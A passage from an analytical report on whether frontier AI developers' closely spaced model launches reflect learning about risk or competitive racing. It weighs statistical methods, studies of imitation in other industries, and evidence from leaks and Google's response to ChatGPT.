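The launches of late October and November 2026 were reported as a cluster before most of them had happened. On 2 November, iFeng's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were in the densest week of flagship launches in history. The report relied on leaks, including a user's billing record that listed GPT-6.2 Astra and a reference to Claude Mythos 5.5 in Anthropic's source code. It also described a "Fable 5.5" as the version for general sale.

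The actual dates were more spread out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and the version number differed from the leaked one. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives the same date and specifies US time. The time zone can determine whether two launches on different continents fall on the same day.

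Carbon's launch on 28 October brings the total to three in 15 working days, with no two in the same week. Five developers launching at random would average 2.4 launches in that time, so the three that made headlines are close to what chance would produce. A launch by xAI or Meta in those weeks would raise the count.

Segreto's figures also allow a rough check for clustering across the first half of 2026. If launches came at random with an average gap of 8 days, the median gap would be about 5.5 days. Clustering would lower the median, because it produces many very short gaps and a few long ones. Segreto reports a median of 7 days, so the launches were, if anything, more evenly spaced than random launches would be. With only 23 releases, the difference could easily be luck, and some evenness is natural anyway because a developer that has just launched a flagship seldom has another ready the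 next week.

### Models in which one launch triggers another

Statisticians have a better tool than counting pairs. In a Hawkes model, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, each event temporarily raises the rate at which further events occur. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. For launches, the rate on day *t* would be

*R*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *a* exp[−*b*(*t* − *t*ₖ)],

where *μ* is the rate at which launches occur without any trigger and the sum runs over all earlier launches, at times *t*ₖ. Each launch adds *a* to the daily rate, and this addition fades at a speed set by *b*. Over time, one launch directly triggers *a*/*b* others on average. If that ratio were 0.3, an industry with 28 untriggered launches a year would have 28/(1 − 0.3) = 40 in all, and 12 of them would be responses to earlier launches, including responses to responses.

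Unlike a count of same-day pairs, this method uses every gap between launches, from hours to weeks, and estimates how long a launch's effect lasts. A fuller version gives each developer its own launch rate and estimates separately how much an Anthropic launch raises OpenAI's rate and how much an OpenAI launch raises Anthropic's. But with five developers, there are 20 such one-way effects to estimate from only about 40 launches a year. Several years of data would help only if the effects stayed the same over a period when the developers' own schedules sped up by a factor of three or four.

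The deeper trouble is that an unobserved common cause leaves the same trace as a trigger. Imagine that no developer pays any attention to the others, but that the year divides equally into quiet periods, with 0.08 launches per working day, and busy ones, with 0.24. The busy periods might precede industry conferences or follow the delivery of new chips. The average rate is 0.16. A launch is three times as likely to have come from a busy period as from a quiet one, so just after a launch the expected rate is

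0.75 × 0.24 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.20.

The rate after a launch is therefore a quarter higher than usual, even though no launch has triggered another. A researcher who fits a Hawkes model without including the busy periods would mistake the excess for triggering. The researcher can let *μ* vary with known events, such as conferences, but not with events known only inside the companies. Researchers studying clustered corporate defaults had the same problem.

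Differences in direction do not reliably show that one developer is following another either. If OpenAI tended to launch soon after Anthropic but not the reverse, OpenAI might be following Anthropic, or both might be reacting to the same event, with Anthropic reacting faster. Even a trigger that survived all these checks would show only that one launch prompts another. The model has no term for the reason, so it would fit a follower that was reassured about hazard as well as one that feared losing sales.

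### What lead time rules out

The length of a gap can rule out some explanations. On 22 September, as on 5 February, the second developer had no time to learn from the first one's users or to do its safety work in response. Gulf News reported that independent researchers had tested Opus 5.5 before release, which means their testing ended before either launch.

A rival can learn a good deal about demand for a new model and its technical performance in under a week. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model on 20 January 2025, for example, share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, once data on adoption and outside analyses had circulated, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). Evidence about serious but rare harm takes much longer to build up. In the eight days between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, OpenAI could have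 learned how well Fable was selling, but very little about whether it was dangerous.

Anthropic could also have changed its prices. It charged $8 per million tokens (the units of text that models process) of input to Fable 5.2 and $40 per million of output. According to Mynavi News, OpenAI's standard rates for GPT-6.2 Astra are also $8 and $40, after a 20% cut. An exact match with the main competing product looks like rivalry, but the two companies may have been keeping to an existing pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the June version of Fable at $10 and $50, the same as the first Astra. A developer can change its prices in an afternoon, so a matching price is no evidence that the launch itself was a response.

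When two releases are close together, the second model cannot have been built in response to the first, but its release may have been timed in response. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’* reports that insiders described an urgent push earlier that month to speed up development in answer to Google's Gemini 3. A company cannot train a frontier model from scratch in a week or two, so most of GPT-5.2 must have existed before the push began. If the insiders were right, Gemini 3 changed the release date and perhaps the last stages of work. The release dates alone would not reveal this, because the two launches would still have been a few weeks apart if OpenAI had kept to its original plan.

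The order of launches can also mislead. The leaks that iFeng reported suggest that rivals sometimes learn of a model before its launch. If the billing record was genuine, GPT-6.2 Astra was already handling customers' work at least a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, so OpenAI could not have built it in response to Fable. Anthropic, however, could have learned that Astra was coming and launched Fable first in response. The leak is weak evidence because it was wrong about Anthropic's version number, but it shows why a researcher cannot assume that the developer that launched second was the follower.

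### Models held in reserve

A developer that holds finished models in reserve could respond to a competitor's release within days. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, close to the capability of the best American models. Taboga recounts that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came out a few days later and overtook Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, and that Google also released new models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some commentators speculated that American developers hold back trained models to release when a competitor advances. Taboga considers the sequence consistent with this strategy but says no public evidence confirms it.

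The sequence is not much evidence for the conjecture, because something similar would often happen by chance. If Moonshot is added to the five developers in the earlier baseline, at least one of those five would launch within five working days of Kimi K3 a little over half the time, even if none of them had heard of it. To support the conjecture, observers would have to list all rival advances, including those that were not quickly followed by a release. They would also need to know when Opus 5 was finished.

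Developers sometimes hold back models they could sell. When Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June as a Mythos-class model that it had made safe for general use, a small group of organisations already had access to Claude Mythos Preview. A developer might keep a model from general sale until safeguards are ready, or save it for a rival's launch, and the two would look the same to outsiders.

A trained model also isn't always ready to sell. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. A rival with the same shortage might hold a finished model until more chips arrived, so its release date would depend on chip deliveries.

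Proof that a developer had held back a finished model would still be valuable. If Anthropic had finished Opus 5 in May and released it in July, the two companies finishing their models at about the same time could not explain why Opus 5 came out in the week after Moonshot's Kimi K3. We still would not know whether Anthropic had been waiting for a competitive threat, for reassurance about risk, or for something unrelated to Moonshot.

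### Catching up where a developer lags

A new model's strengths may show a response to rivals that its release date does not. Raman and colleagues examined whether developers improve most where they trail their competitors. They used eight categories of the LM Arena ratings, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. For each new model from 12 developers, the researchers compared its improvement in a category with how far the developer had trailed the best rival just before the release.

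A gap 10 rating points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement, and the estimate was positive for 10 of the 12 developers. The coefficient was 0.48 with a standard error of about 0.12, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The calculation adjusts for each developer's usual progress in a category and for anything that raised scores in that category across all developers in the same quarter, which removes part of the effect of shared methods and chips. Raman and colleagues also checked whether random error in the ratings could produce the pattern, since an unluckily low score tends to be followed by a higher one. They found that random error alone could not.

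The result is consistent with competitive pressure, but other findings in the paper weaken that interpretation. A developer can trail a rival in mathematics because the rival is unusually strong or because the developer itself is weak. Raman and colleagues separated these two causes and found that improvement was associated mainly with the developer's own weaknesses. A developer that ignored its rivals might show the same pattern, because the easiest improvements are often in whatever it does worst. Raman and colleagues rely partly on these diminishing returns in their formal model to explain catching up.

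The design is also poorly suited to detecting responses to a rival. In a given quarter, the best rival's score in mathematics is nearly the same for every developer that trails that rival. Adjusting for each quarter therefore removes most of the variation in rivals' strength, leaving mostly variation in developers' own scores. Raman and colleagues do not claim a causal effect, noting that competition and model development evolve together, which makes causes especially hard to assign. Their data describe the content of releases and include nothing about why a developer chose a date or what it believed about risk.

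The number of follow-on releases would have risen even if each developer had kept to its old schedule, because more launches now have a recent rival of comparable capability. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53%, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4. The number of possible pairs among those developers grows roughly with the square of their number, so it rose nearly sixfold.

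### Outside events that move dates

Governments have moved some release dates. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the model would go first to a short list of trusted partners and that the government would approve access "customer by customer". The request came out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The account is second-hand, based on reports of what Altman said internally.

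Altman spoke to staff on 24 June, 15 days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. If a researcher dated GPT-5.6 by its preview, it would look like a quick follow-on release, which might suggest a race. Dating it by general availability would give a longer gap, and the researcher might suppose that OpenAI had held back to see how Fable 5 fared, even though officials would have caused part of that gap.

A common shock has to affect several companies, and the official concerns behind the request to one company also reached others. GovAI, writing about European access, reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull both Fable and the restricted Mythos. Tom's Hardware, reporting on Gemini 4 Carbon, says Google spoke in October of working with the US government on screening and testing before release. If one government office tests several developers' models, its workload could determine the order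 and spacing of their launches, and a Hawkes model fitted to the release dates would wrongly represent later launches as responses to earlier ones.

The first release may help cause such a shock. Officials may have become more worried about GPT-5.6 because they had just seen what a model of the same class, Fable 5, could do. Anthropic's launch would then have affected OpenAI's date through the government, without reassuring OpenAI or taking its customers. The request might also have changed OpenAI's beliefs by showing how little risk officials would tolerate.

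GovAI's dataset shows the effect of regulation on a larger scale. It has an advantage over a single list of launch dates because it compares when the same model was released in different places. Anthropic's beliefs about a model's hazards and its engineers' progress on that model were largely the same on both sides of the Atlantic, so a delay only in Europe points to a cause in Europe.

Of the 375 releases, 11% reached the European Union later than the United States or not at all, and the same was true of 7% in the United Kingdom. Meta had the highest rate, with about 26% of its releases delayed or withheld in the EU and 15% in the UK. GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing capacity or missing language support. It inferred these causes from public sources and calls the attribution to regulation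 tentative. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable.

The measured lag between a model's American and European releases can depend on which product's release date is used. The EU had to wait 71 days for the web app of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model in the world, but European developers got access through the programming interface at the same time as American developers.

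These regional differences could also help to separate learning from competitive pressure. News about a model's hazards spreads across borders immediately, but the model takes customers from competitors only where it is sold. If regulation kept a Meta model out of the EU for several months, and competitors released their own models sooner in the United States but not in the EU, fear of losing customers would explain the difference better than reassurance about risk, which they would have had in both places. GovAI set out to measure delays and their causes, not rivals' responses to them. Its cases would also be of limited use here, because data protection law binds Meta's competitors too, and because companies that plan a single worldwide launch would show no difference between regions even if they had chosen the date because of competition.

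## How studies in other fields separated learning from rivalry

A rival's model launch both reassures other developers and threatens them commercially, so release dates cannot separate the two effects. Economists and political scientists have found settings where only one effect occurs, or where the two affect different people. Their study designs show what it would take to sort AI developers' follow-on releases into the two kinds of imitation that Lieberman and Asaba describe, information-based and rivalry-based.

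### A choice without its consequences

Someone who decides to buy an investment normally ends up owning it. If a friend then buys the same one, the friend may have taken the decision as a sign of quality, or may not want to miss a return that the first buyer will enjoy. *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects* (Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues, 2014) used a lottery to separate the decision to buy from ownership.

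In early 2012, a Brazilian brokerage telephoned 150 pairs of clients, each pair friends or relatives, and offered them an investment it had created for the experiment. The minimum stake was about half the median client's monthly income. The broker called one member of each pair first. If that client wanted to buy, a computerized lottery with even odds decided whether the purchase went through. The broker called the other member later the same day and, at random, either said nothing about the first client or revealed both the first client's choice and the lottery result.

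In 78 of the pairs, the first client wanted to buy. Their partners responded as follows.

| What the second client heard | Chose to invest |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the partner | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| The partner wanted to invest but lost the lottery | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| The partner wanted to invest and did | 26 of 28 (93%) |

Learning from the partner's choice raised the rate by 29 percentage points, and the partner's ownership raised it by another 22. Both effects are probably real, but the groups were too small to estimate them precisely. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 2 to 55 points for learning and about 1 to 43 for ownership.

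The result depends on the assumption that losing the lottery changed only what the partner owned. A follow-up survey later that year gives some reason to doubt this. Of the clients whose partner had won, 74% said that the partner's choice had improved their opinion of the investment, compared with 57% of those whose partner had lost. The gap could be due to chance. If it was real, some of the apparent effect of ownership was extra learning, though probably not much. Clients whose opinion had improved were 31 percentage points more likely to buy, so the 17-point gap in opinion would account for only about 5 of the 22 points attributed to ownership.

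Almost all the learning occurred among clients who rated their own financial knowledge as low. Hearing of their partner's choice raised these clients' investment by 58 points. The estimate for clients who rated their knowledge higher was slightly below zero, with a wide margin of error. A frontier developer resembles the knowledgeable clients more, because it has its own specialists and test results. If the pattern carries over, a small company with little capacity for testing would be more willing than OpenAI or Google to treat a rival's launch as evidence of safety.

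The AI equivalent of a lost lottery would be a developer that publicly approves a model but then cannot sell it, for a reason unrelated to risk. Rivals would learn that the developer judged the model acceptable, but they would lose no customers to it. If they still hurried their own releases, competitive pressure could not be the reason. A government order to withhold a dangerous model would not work as a test, because rivals would also learn about the hazard from the order. A shortage of computing capacity, like the one Moonshot had after it released Kimi K3, comes closer, but shortages tend to follow strong demand, which is when rivals have the most to fear.

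Even with a suitable cause, there would be too few cases. Bursztyn and colleagues only just detected an effect of 29 points with 50 clients. If two launches a year failed for unrelated reasons and four other developers were watching each time, it would take three years to observe 24 reactions. Those reactions would not be independent, since the four developers would be responding to the same events.

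Random assignment is more practical with people than with companies. A researcher could give the same invented test report to staff who review releases and randomly divide them into three groups. One group would hear that a rival had approved a similar model but not yet shipped it, another that the rival's model was already on sale, and the third nothing about a rival. Comparing the groups' recommendations would separate learning from competitive pressure. The experiment would show how reviewers reason when no revenue is at stake, which may differ from what their company does.

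### News that reaches rivals in different positions

Most industries have no lottery, but some produce news that matters to different firms for different reasons. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) studied what drug companies did with their own projects after a competitor abandoned one. It classified drugs by the disease they treat, which determines who competes with whom, and by their mechanism, meaning the molecule in the body they act on and what they do to it. Two drugs can treat the same disease through different mechanisms, or use the same mechanism to treat different diseases.

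An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose a project has a 30% chance of earning 100, so its expected earnings are 30, and finishing it would cost 25.

- A competitor's drug for the same disease fails, but it worked by a different mechanism. The market is now less crowded and success would earn 130. The project is worth 39, and the company continues.
- A drug with the same mechanism fails against another disease. The chance of success falls to 15%, the project is worth 15, and the company stops.
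- A drug with the same mechanism fails against the same disease. The project is worth at most 19.5, and the company stops even though it has one competitor fewer.

Rivalry and learning therefore push in opposite directions after a failure, whereas after a successful launch both can push a follower to hurry.

Krieger's data cover 10,639 projects between 1997 and 2014, all in phase II trials, which are usually the first real test of whether a drug works in patients. Companies abandoned 1.2% of them in an average quarter. The table shows how that rate changed in the two quarters after a competitor's failure, compared with projects without such news that were of similar age and for the same disease.

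| Competitor's failed drug | Change in the rate of abandonment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same disease, different mechanism | 5% lower | 14% lower to 5% higher |
| Different disease, same mechanism | 17% higher | 5% to 31% higher |
| Same disease, same mechanism | 109% higher | 72% to 155% higher |

On average, companies reacted to what they learned about their own drug from a failure and hardly at all to the loss of a competitor. Their reaction to failures by their closest rivals was far larger than the other two reactions combined. Krieger's main explanation is that companies learn more about a drug's prospects from a failure against the same disease, because the side effects considered tolerable differ between diseases. He also allows that companies may notice such failures more.

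Diseases with few competing projects were an exception to this average. Companies working on them became significantly less likely to give up after a competitor with a different mechanism failed. Losing one of three rivals may matter much more than losing one of thirty. Frontier AI has few developers, so rivalry should have a larger effect there than it did in the average drug market.

Krieger also found no reaction to phase II failures among companies whose own drugs had reached phase III. Like the knowledgeable Brazilian investors, these companies had better evidence of their own, because their drugs had passed more tests. Even among phase II projects, learning changed few final decisions. Krieger estimates that without it companies would have abandoned about 5% fewer projects, or 129 out of some 2,550.

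The design requires three assumptions, and each is harder to defend for AI.

This method assumes that companies don't see a rival's failure coming. Krieger's study of drug companies supports that assumption, since it found no rise in abandonments in the three quarters before the news. The assumption may not hold for AI, because news about models leaks and a developer may hear of a rival's trouble weeks before the public does.

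This approach also requires that companies not delay their own trials to see how competitors fare. Waiting uses up a drug company's patent protection, but AI developers face no such deadline, and in the model of Choi and colleagues, waiting can be the better choice.

Finally, the method requires that nothing else affect similar projects at the same time. Two drugs with the same mechanism might fail within months of each other because the mechanism does not work, even if neither company learned anything from the other. Krieger checked for this by looking only at projects in their first six quarters of phase II. A typical trial lasts ten quarters, so most of these companies did not yet have their own results, and the reaction was still about the same size. He argues that common shocks are rare in medicine because demand for treatments changes slowly, and he names software and self-driving cars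 as fields where demand changes faster.

An AI version would start from an incident involving one developer's model and sort other developers by whether they shared its customers and its technology. However, the leading developers share both. Krieger handled a similar problem by studying projects instead of firms, and a single AI company also has many products. After a serious failure of a rival's coding agent, for example, Google would have reason to worry about its own coding agent, which has the same customers and similar technology, and about an agent for laboratory research, which has similar technology but different customers. Delaying both would suggest learning. Comparing products within one company also removes differences in caution between companies, although the same managers may approve both products.

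A study like Krieger's would be hard to do for AI developers because the records are poor. Drug companies have to register trials in advance, and commercial databases track which projects they drop, so Krieger could see decisions to stop projects as well as to continue them. No comparable register lists AI models in development. An outsider who sees no release cannot tell whether a developer cancelled a model, delayed it or never had one.

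Krieger's results don't directly support a claim about release cascades, for two further reasons. First, the failures he studies include both drugs that harmed patients and drugs that merely did not work. A company that drops a project after learning that a mechanism is useless has learned about technical feasibility, not hazard, so an AI study would have to count only failures that caused or threatened harm. Second, the results cover only bad news. Krieger leaves successes for future work because companies tend to reveal them over several announcements instead of on one day. Even if a developer becomes more cautious after a rival's accident, it may not become less cautious after a rival launches without incident.

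### Pressure that depends on where the customers are

American states have copied lotteries from one another for decades, plausibly because officials saw that a neighbour's lottery raised money without much trouble, or because they saw their own residents driving over the border to buy tickets. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, considered whether adoptions by neighbouring states prompted a state to adopt. Counting the neighbours with lotteries cannot separate the two explanations, because each new lottery next door shows officials how a lottery performs and also competes for their residents' money.

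Berry and Baybeck (2005), in *Using Geographic Information Systems to Study Interstate Competition*, used maps to separate learning from competition. Suppose a state has two neighbours with equally successful lotteries. Three million of its residents live within an hour's drive of one border, and fifty thousand live that close to the other. The state can learn as much from either neighbour, but it could lose sixty times as many ticket buyers to the first. If states respond more strongly where more of their people live near the border, the reason is competition. Berry and Baybeck concluded that lotteries spread through competition rather than learning. They applied the same approach to welfare benefits, where a state might fear that generous payments would attract poor people from elsewhere, and found no evidence of competition. That negative result is reassuring because it shows that the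 method does not always find competition.

The inference holds only if learning does not depend on where people live. That might not be true if, for example, a large city near the border receives the neighbour's television and newspapers, so its politicians hear more about the neighbour's lottery. Population near the border would then measure information as well as competition.

In AI, the share of a developer's business that a rival's new model could take plays the same role as the border. Suppose a rival launches a model for programmers. A developer that earns 60% of its revenue from programmers has much more to lose than one that earns 10%, but both learn the same thing about the danger of releasing such a model. If the more exposed developer brings its next release forward and the other does not, competitive pressure is the more likely cause. This comparison uses every launch, including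 those that cause no trouble, so it provides many more observations than a study of accidents. If five developers make a total of 40 launches a year, and each of the other four could respond to each launch, there are 160 possible responses to observe.

The count of 160 observations overstates the design's strength, because a developer's mix of customers changes slowly and most observations would repeat the same comparisons among a few companies. The company that earns most from programmers probably also has the most similar model and is closest to finishing its next version, so the study would also have to measure similarity and readiness. It would also need revenue by product and type of customer, which private companies rarely publish in detail.

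Some political scientists test several explanations at once by giving each its own measure. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) examined three types of antismoking policy in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence that cities learned from earlier adopters, competed with nearby cities, imitated larger ones and yielded to coercion by state governments. Because all four influences operated in the same period, proof that one mattered would not have ruled out the others. Likewise, finding that competition hastened an AI developer's follow-on release would not show that the developer had learned nothing.

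Smoking rules also suggest that AI researchers could study whether developers copy rivals' costly safeguards, instead of studying release dates. A city that bans smoking in restaurants may lose diners to the next town, so competition can discourage a ban even when other cities' experience supports it. Similarly, if a rival adds a strict check on users and the check works well, a developer that learns from this has reason to copy it, while a developer worried about sales has reason to leave it out and take the customers who find it irritating. Learning and competition would give developers opposite incentives, as they do after a drug fails.

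Political scientists usually distinguish a further mechanism, emulation, in which officials adopt a policy because it has come to seem appropriate. *Policy Diffusion* lists it alongside learning and competition, and argues that the spread of policies is more political than technocratic. An official who copies a law because voters elsewhere liked it has learned about the law's reception rather than its effects. An AI study would similarly need to separate learning that a release was tolerated from learning how hazardous it was, which researchers can't do with maps or revenue figures.

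### When the answer depends on a statistical model

Other researchers had no lottery or border to exploit, so they relied on a model of how firms or people behave. Their conclusions are reliable only if the model is accurate, and one famous finding no longer held under a better model.

In the 1950s, doctors in four Illinois towns began prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline. Sociologists attributed the pace of adoption partly to the influence of colleagues, and the case became a standard example of social contagion. In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) reanalyzed the data and found that the evidence of contagion disappeared when they controlled for how heavily drug companies had advertised. Doctors had acted alike at least partly because the same salesmen and journals reached them all.

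For AI developers, a delivery of new chips or a training method spread by departing staff could have an effect like that of the advertising. Anyone who claims that one launch triggers another should account for such influences and check whether the effect remains, though outsiders seldom know when each developer received its chips.

When researchers can't observe a common influence, they can try to infer it. Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018), in *Exploring the Sources of Default Clustering*, asked why American companies tend to default on their debts in waves. Their model is related to the Hawkes model but also includes economic conditions and a hidden factor affecting all companies. Even with the hidden factor included, they found that defaults spread from firm to firm. Adding a missing cause can therefore eliminate a finding of contagion, as it did for the doctors, or the finding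 can survive, and nobody can say in advance which would happen with AI.

The default study used decades of data from a whole economy. A hidden factor and contagion differ mainly in timing, since the factor drifts up and down while the effect of a default appears at once and then fades. With 40 launches a year, a researcher could hardly tell the two apart. The study's method, like a plain Hawkes model, also cannot separate learning from rivalry.

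Models of market entry also estimate what each firm stands to earn. Toivanen and Waterson (2005), in *Market Structure and Entry*, studied where McDonald's and Burger King opened restaurants in Britain in the early 1990s. Each chain was more likely to open in a town where the other was established, even though a rival's restaurant takes customers. Toivanen and Waterson estimated how a rival's presence affected profits and attributed the extra openings to learning, since a rival's restaurant is a sign that people in the town will buy burgers. This conclusion depends on the model capturing everything else that makes a town attractive. If both chains knew about a new shopping centre that the researchers had missed, the model would count its effect as learning.

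A burger chain decides separately whether to open in each of Britain's hundreds of towns, whereas AI developers mostly launch worldwide on one day. Developers do make some separate decisions about countries, languages and cloud platforms, and GovAI's list of delayed and missing European releases records a few. But the burger chains learned about demand, and an AI developer that follows a rival into Japan or Brazil has probably also learned that customers there will pay. A structural model of entry would therefore be good evidence that developers watch one another, but not that they have changed their minds about risk.

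Almirall, Willmott and Cortés (2026), in *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades*, simulated 1,000 firms under different rules for copying their neighbours. When firms copied whatever was common, the new technology reached about 1% of them. When they copied only neighbours that outperformed them, it spread through the population. Much of this difference follows from the simulation's settings. Under the first rule, a typical firm with four neighbours needed at least three of them to have adopted, which almost never happened when 1% of firms started with the technology. A firm that copied only better performers might need just one. Real data could show whether AI developers respond to how many rivals have released or to how well those rivals did. But success in the simulation means growth, and a firm may copy a growing rival because it has learned what works or because it fears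 being left behind.

### What an equivalent AI study would need

The study would have to record decisions as well as releases. It would need a list of the models each developer had in preparation, including those it delayed or abandoned, with the dates when each was ready and when managers approved it. It would also need the developer's own assessment of risk before and after the rival's news. Bursztyn and colleagues could say more about learning because they asked clients whether their opinion of the investment had changed, but the clients were answering from memory several months later. A developer's written risk assessments would be better evidence, provided they predate the decision and were not written to justify it.

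The rival's news would have to be about hazards and come at a time unrelated to the follower's own progress. The researcher would also need to know how much each follower's customers and technology overlapped with the rival's, and the two overlaps would have to differ for at least some followers or products.

Better records would not make up for the small number of developers. Suppose five developers are observed for three years, giving 60 quarterly observations, half of them soon after a rival's accident. Suppose also that a developer normally delays a model in 10% of quarters and that an accident doubles that rate, about the size of Krieger's largest effect. The expected result is six delays after accidents and three at other times. If accidents had no effect, a gap at least that wide would still arise by chance about one time in three.

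Krieger's design still suits AI releases best, because learning and rivalry predict different reactions and serious incidents usually have a public date. With so few developers, it would work better as a series of case studies than as a regression. Before looking at how developers reacted to an incident, the researcher would write down which products each developer should delay if it was learning about hazard, and which it should leave alone or speed up if it was responding to competition. If seven such predictions were independent and each had an even chance of being right by luck, all seven would be right less than 1% of the time. Developers influence one another, so the true probability would be higher. Correctly predicting that a company will leave its release schedule alone is also weak evidence if the company seldom changes it.

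Comparing developers by their exposure to a rival's launch is the next most promising approach. It applies directly to launches, the subject of any claim about follow-on releases, and companies could give the revenue figures to a researcher or regulator in confidence. However, it is better at detecting competitive pressure than learning. If exposed and sheltered developers respond equally, the cause might be learning, shared readiness, or a common shock. Telling these apart would still require the developers' records of what they believed and when their models were ready.

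## What internal documents and testimony reveal about release decisions

A developer's records can show what it believed about risk, when its model was ready and who set the launch date. Outsiders have seen some of these records through leaks, news reports and lawsuits. The records they have seen contain much about competitive pressure and a little about how companies expected the public to react, but almost nothing about one developer's release changing another's estimate of harm.

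### What a decisive document would contain

A single document seldom shows whether a developer learned from a rival's release or felt pressured by it, because each explanation concerns what changed, or did not change, after that release. The best evidence would be two versions of the same record, one from before the release and one from after.

| Explanation | Record from before the rival's release | Record from after it |
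|---|---|---|
| Learning about hazard | A risk estimate too high to permit release | A lower estimate that cites the rival's release or its results, and an approval that relies on it |
| Learning about tolerance | A forecast of hostile users, press or regulators | A milder forecast, with the same estimate of harm |
| Competitive pressure | A planned date and test schedule | An earlier date or fewer tests, justified by the threat to sales, with the same estimate of harm |
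| Shared readiness | An approved schedule | The same schedule |
| Common shock | A planned date | A new date that cites an outside request or event |
| Marginal-risk reasoning | An estimate of the harm the model could do | The same estimate, minus the harm that the rival's model already makes possible |

To prove a cascade, a researcher would also need the developer's own test results, and these would have to argue against release.

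Many documents don't distinguish the risk a company expects from the risk it will accept. If a manager writes "we are now comfortable launching", the company may expect less harm than before, or it may have decided to accept more. Only a fall in expected harm would count as learning about the hazard.

How a document reached the public also matters. Anyone can check the wording of a published exhibit. A reporter describing a document chooses which parts to include, and a complaint sets out one side's allegations before a court has tested them. Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, but they can still misremember, and many have a stake in the case.

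### How much a leaked memo proves

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Multiplying the odds of the first explanation against the second by this ratio gives the odds after taking the evidence into account.

The following example is invented. A developer releases a model two weeks after a rival. An observer has narrowed the cause to competitive pressure or learning about hazard, and considers them equally likely. Then a newspaper prints a manager's memo: "We can't leave them the whole market until spring." Suppose a manager would write something like this 50% of the time under competitive pressure and 5% of the time under learning. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds of competitive pressure rise from 1:1 to 10:1, and its probability rises from 50% to 91%.

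That calculation treats the memo as a random draw from the company's files, but leakers choose what to leak. Suppose 20 managers each wrote a memo about the launch and the leaker passed on the most combative one. Under competitive pressure, at least one manager would almost certainly have written a memo of this kind. Under learning, the chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The ratio falls from 10 to about 1.6, and the probability of competitive pressure falls to 61%.

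With only five memos to choose from, the ratio would be 4.3 and the probability 81%. These figures assume that the managers wrote independently. If they had picked up the same phrases from the same meetings, the ratio would lie between the discounted figure and the original 10. A leak unrelated to the memo's contents, such as a lost laptop with one memo on it, would need no discount.

Selective leaking also makes the absence of a leaked document weak evidence. The press would have little interest in a note explaining that a rival's clean record had lowered the risk estimate. If such a note would exist half the time under learning, but only one in fifty of these notes would reach the press, then seeing no such note in the press would lower the probability of learning only from 50% to 49.7%.

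Repeated reports of the same information don't add evidence. Ten articles about one memo count as one piece of evidence, and stories in two newspapers count as less than two if both papers spoke to the same unhappy employees.

### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had its own chatbot, LaMDA, but had offered it to only a few people. At a staff meeting in December, according to Entrepreneur, an employee asked whether holding LaMDA back had been a missed opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, answered that the "reputational risk" meant Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup". Altman had just warned ChatGPT's users not to rely on it for anything important, and Newsio (2022) observed that Google could not do the same.

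Google's plans were changing in the same weeks. The New York Times' *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin* describes a slide presentation that the newspaper's reporters reviewed. A panel of executives that included Dean met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut to go over the company's AI projects. Chief executive Sundar Pichai declared a "code red", and Google's founders returned to review its strategy. The company intended to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* summarises internal memos and audio that The New York Times had obtained earlier, which indicated that Pichai had also reassigned several teams to AI products.

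The presentation also covered safety reviews. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI*, quotes the New York Times passage on this. Under a "Green Lane" initiative, the employees who checked that technology was fair and ethical would approve new AI products faster. Development teams would find ways to conduct their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take. Altman publicly replied that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and said OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful. He was speaking as a competitor, and his reading is not evidence of what Google's executives meant.

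Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Fortune's *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (2023) called the announcement a move against ChatGPT. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch. Quartz later reported that Google had given its team 100 days to build a competitor. Sissie Hsiao, who helped run the project, recalled the instruction as "quality over speed, but fast".

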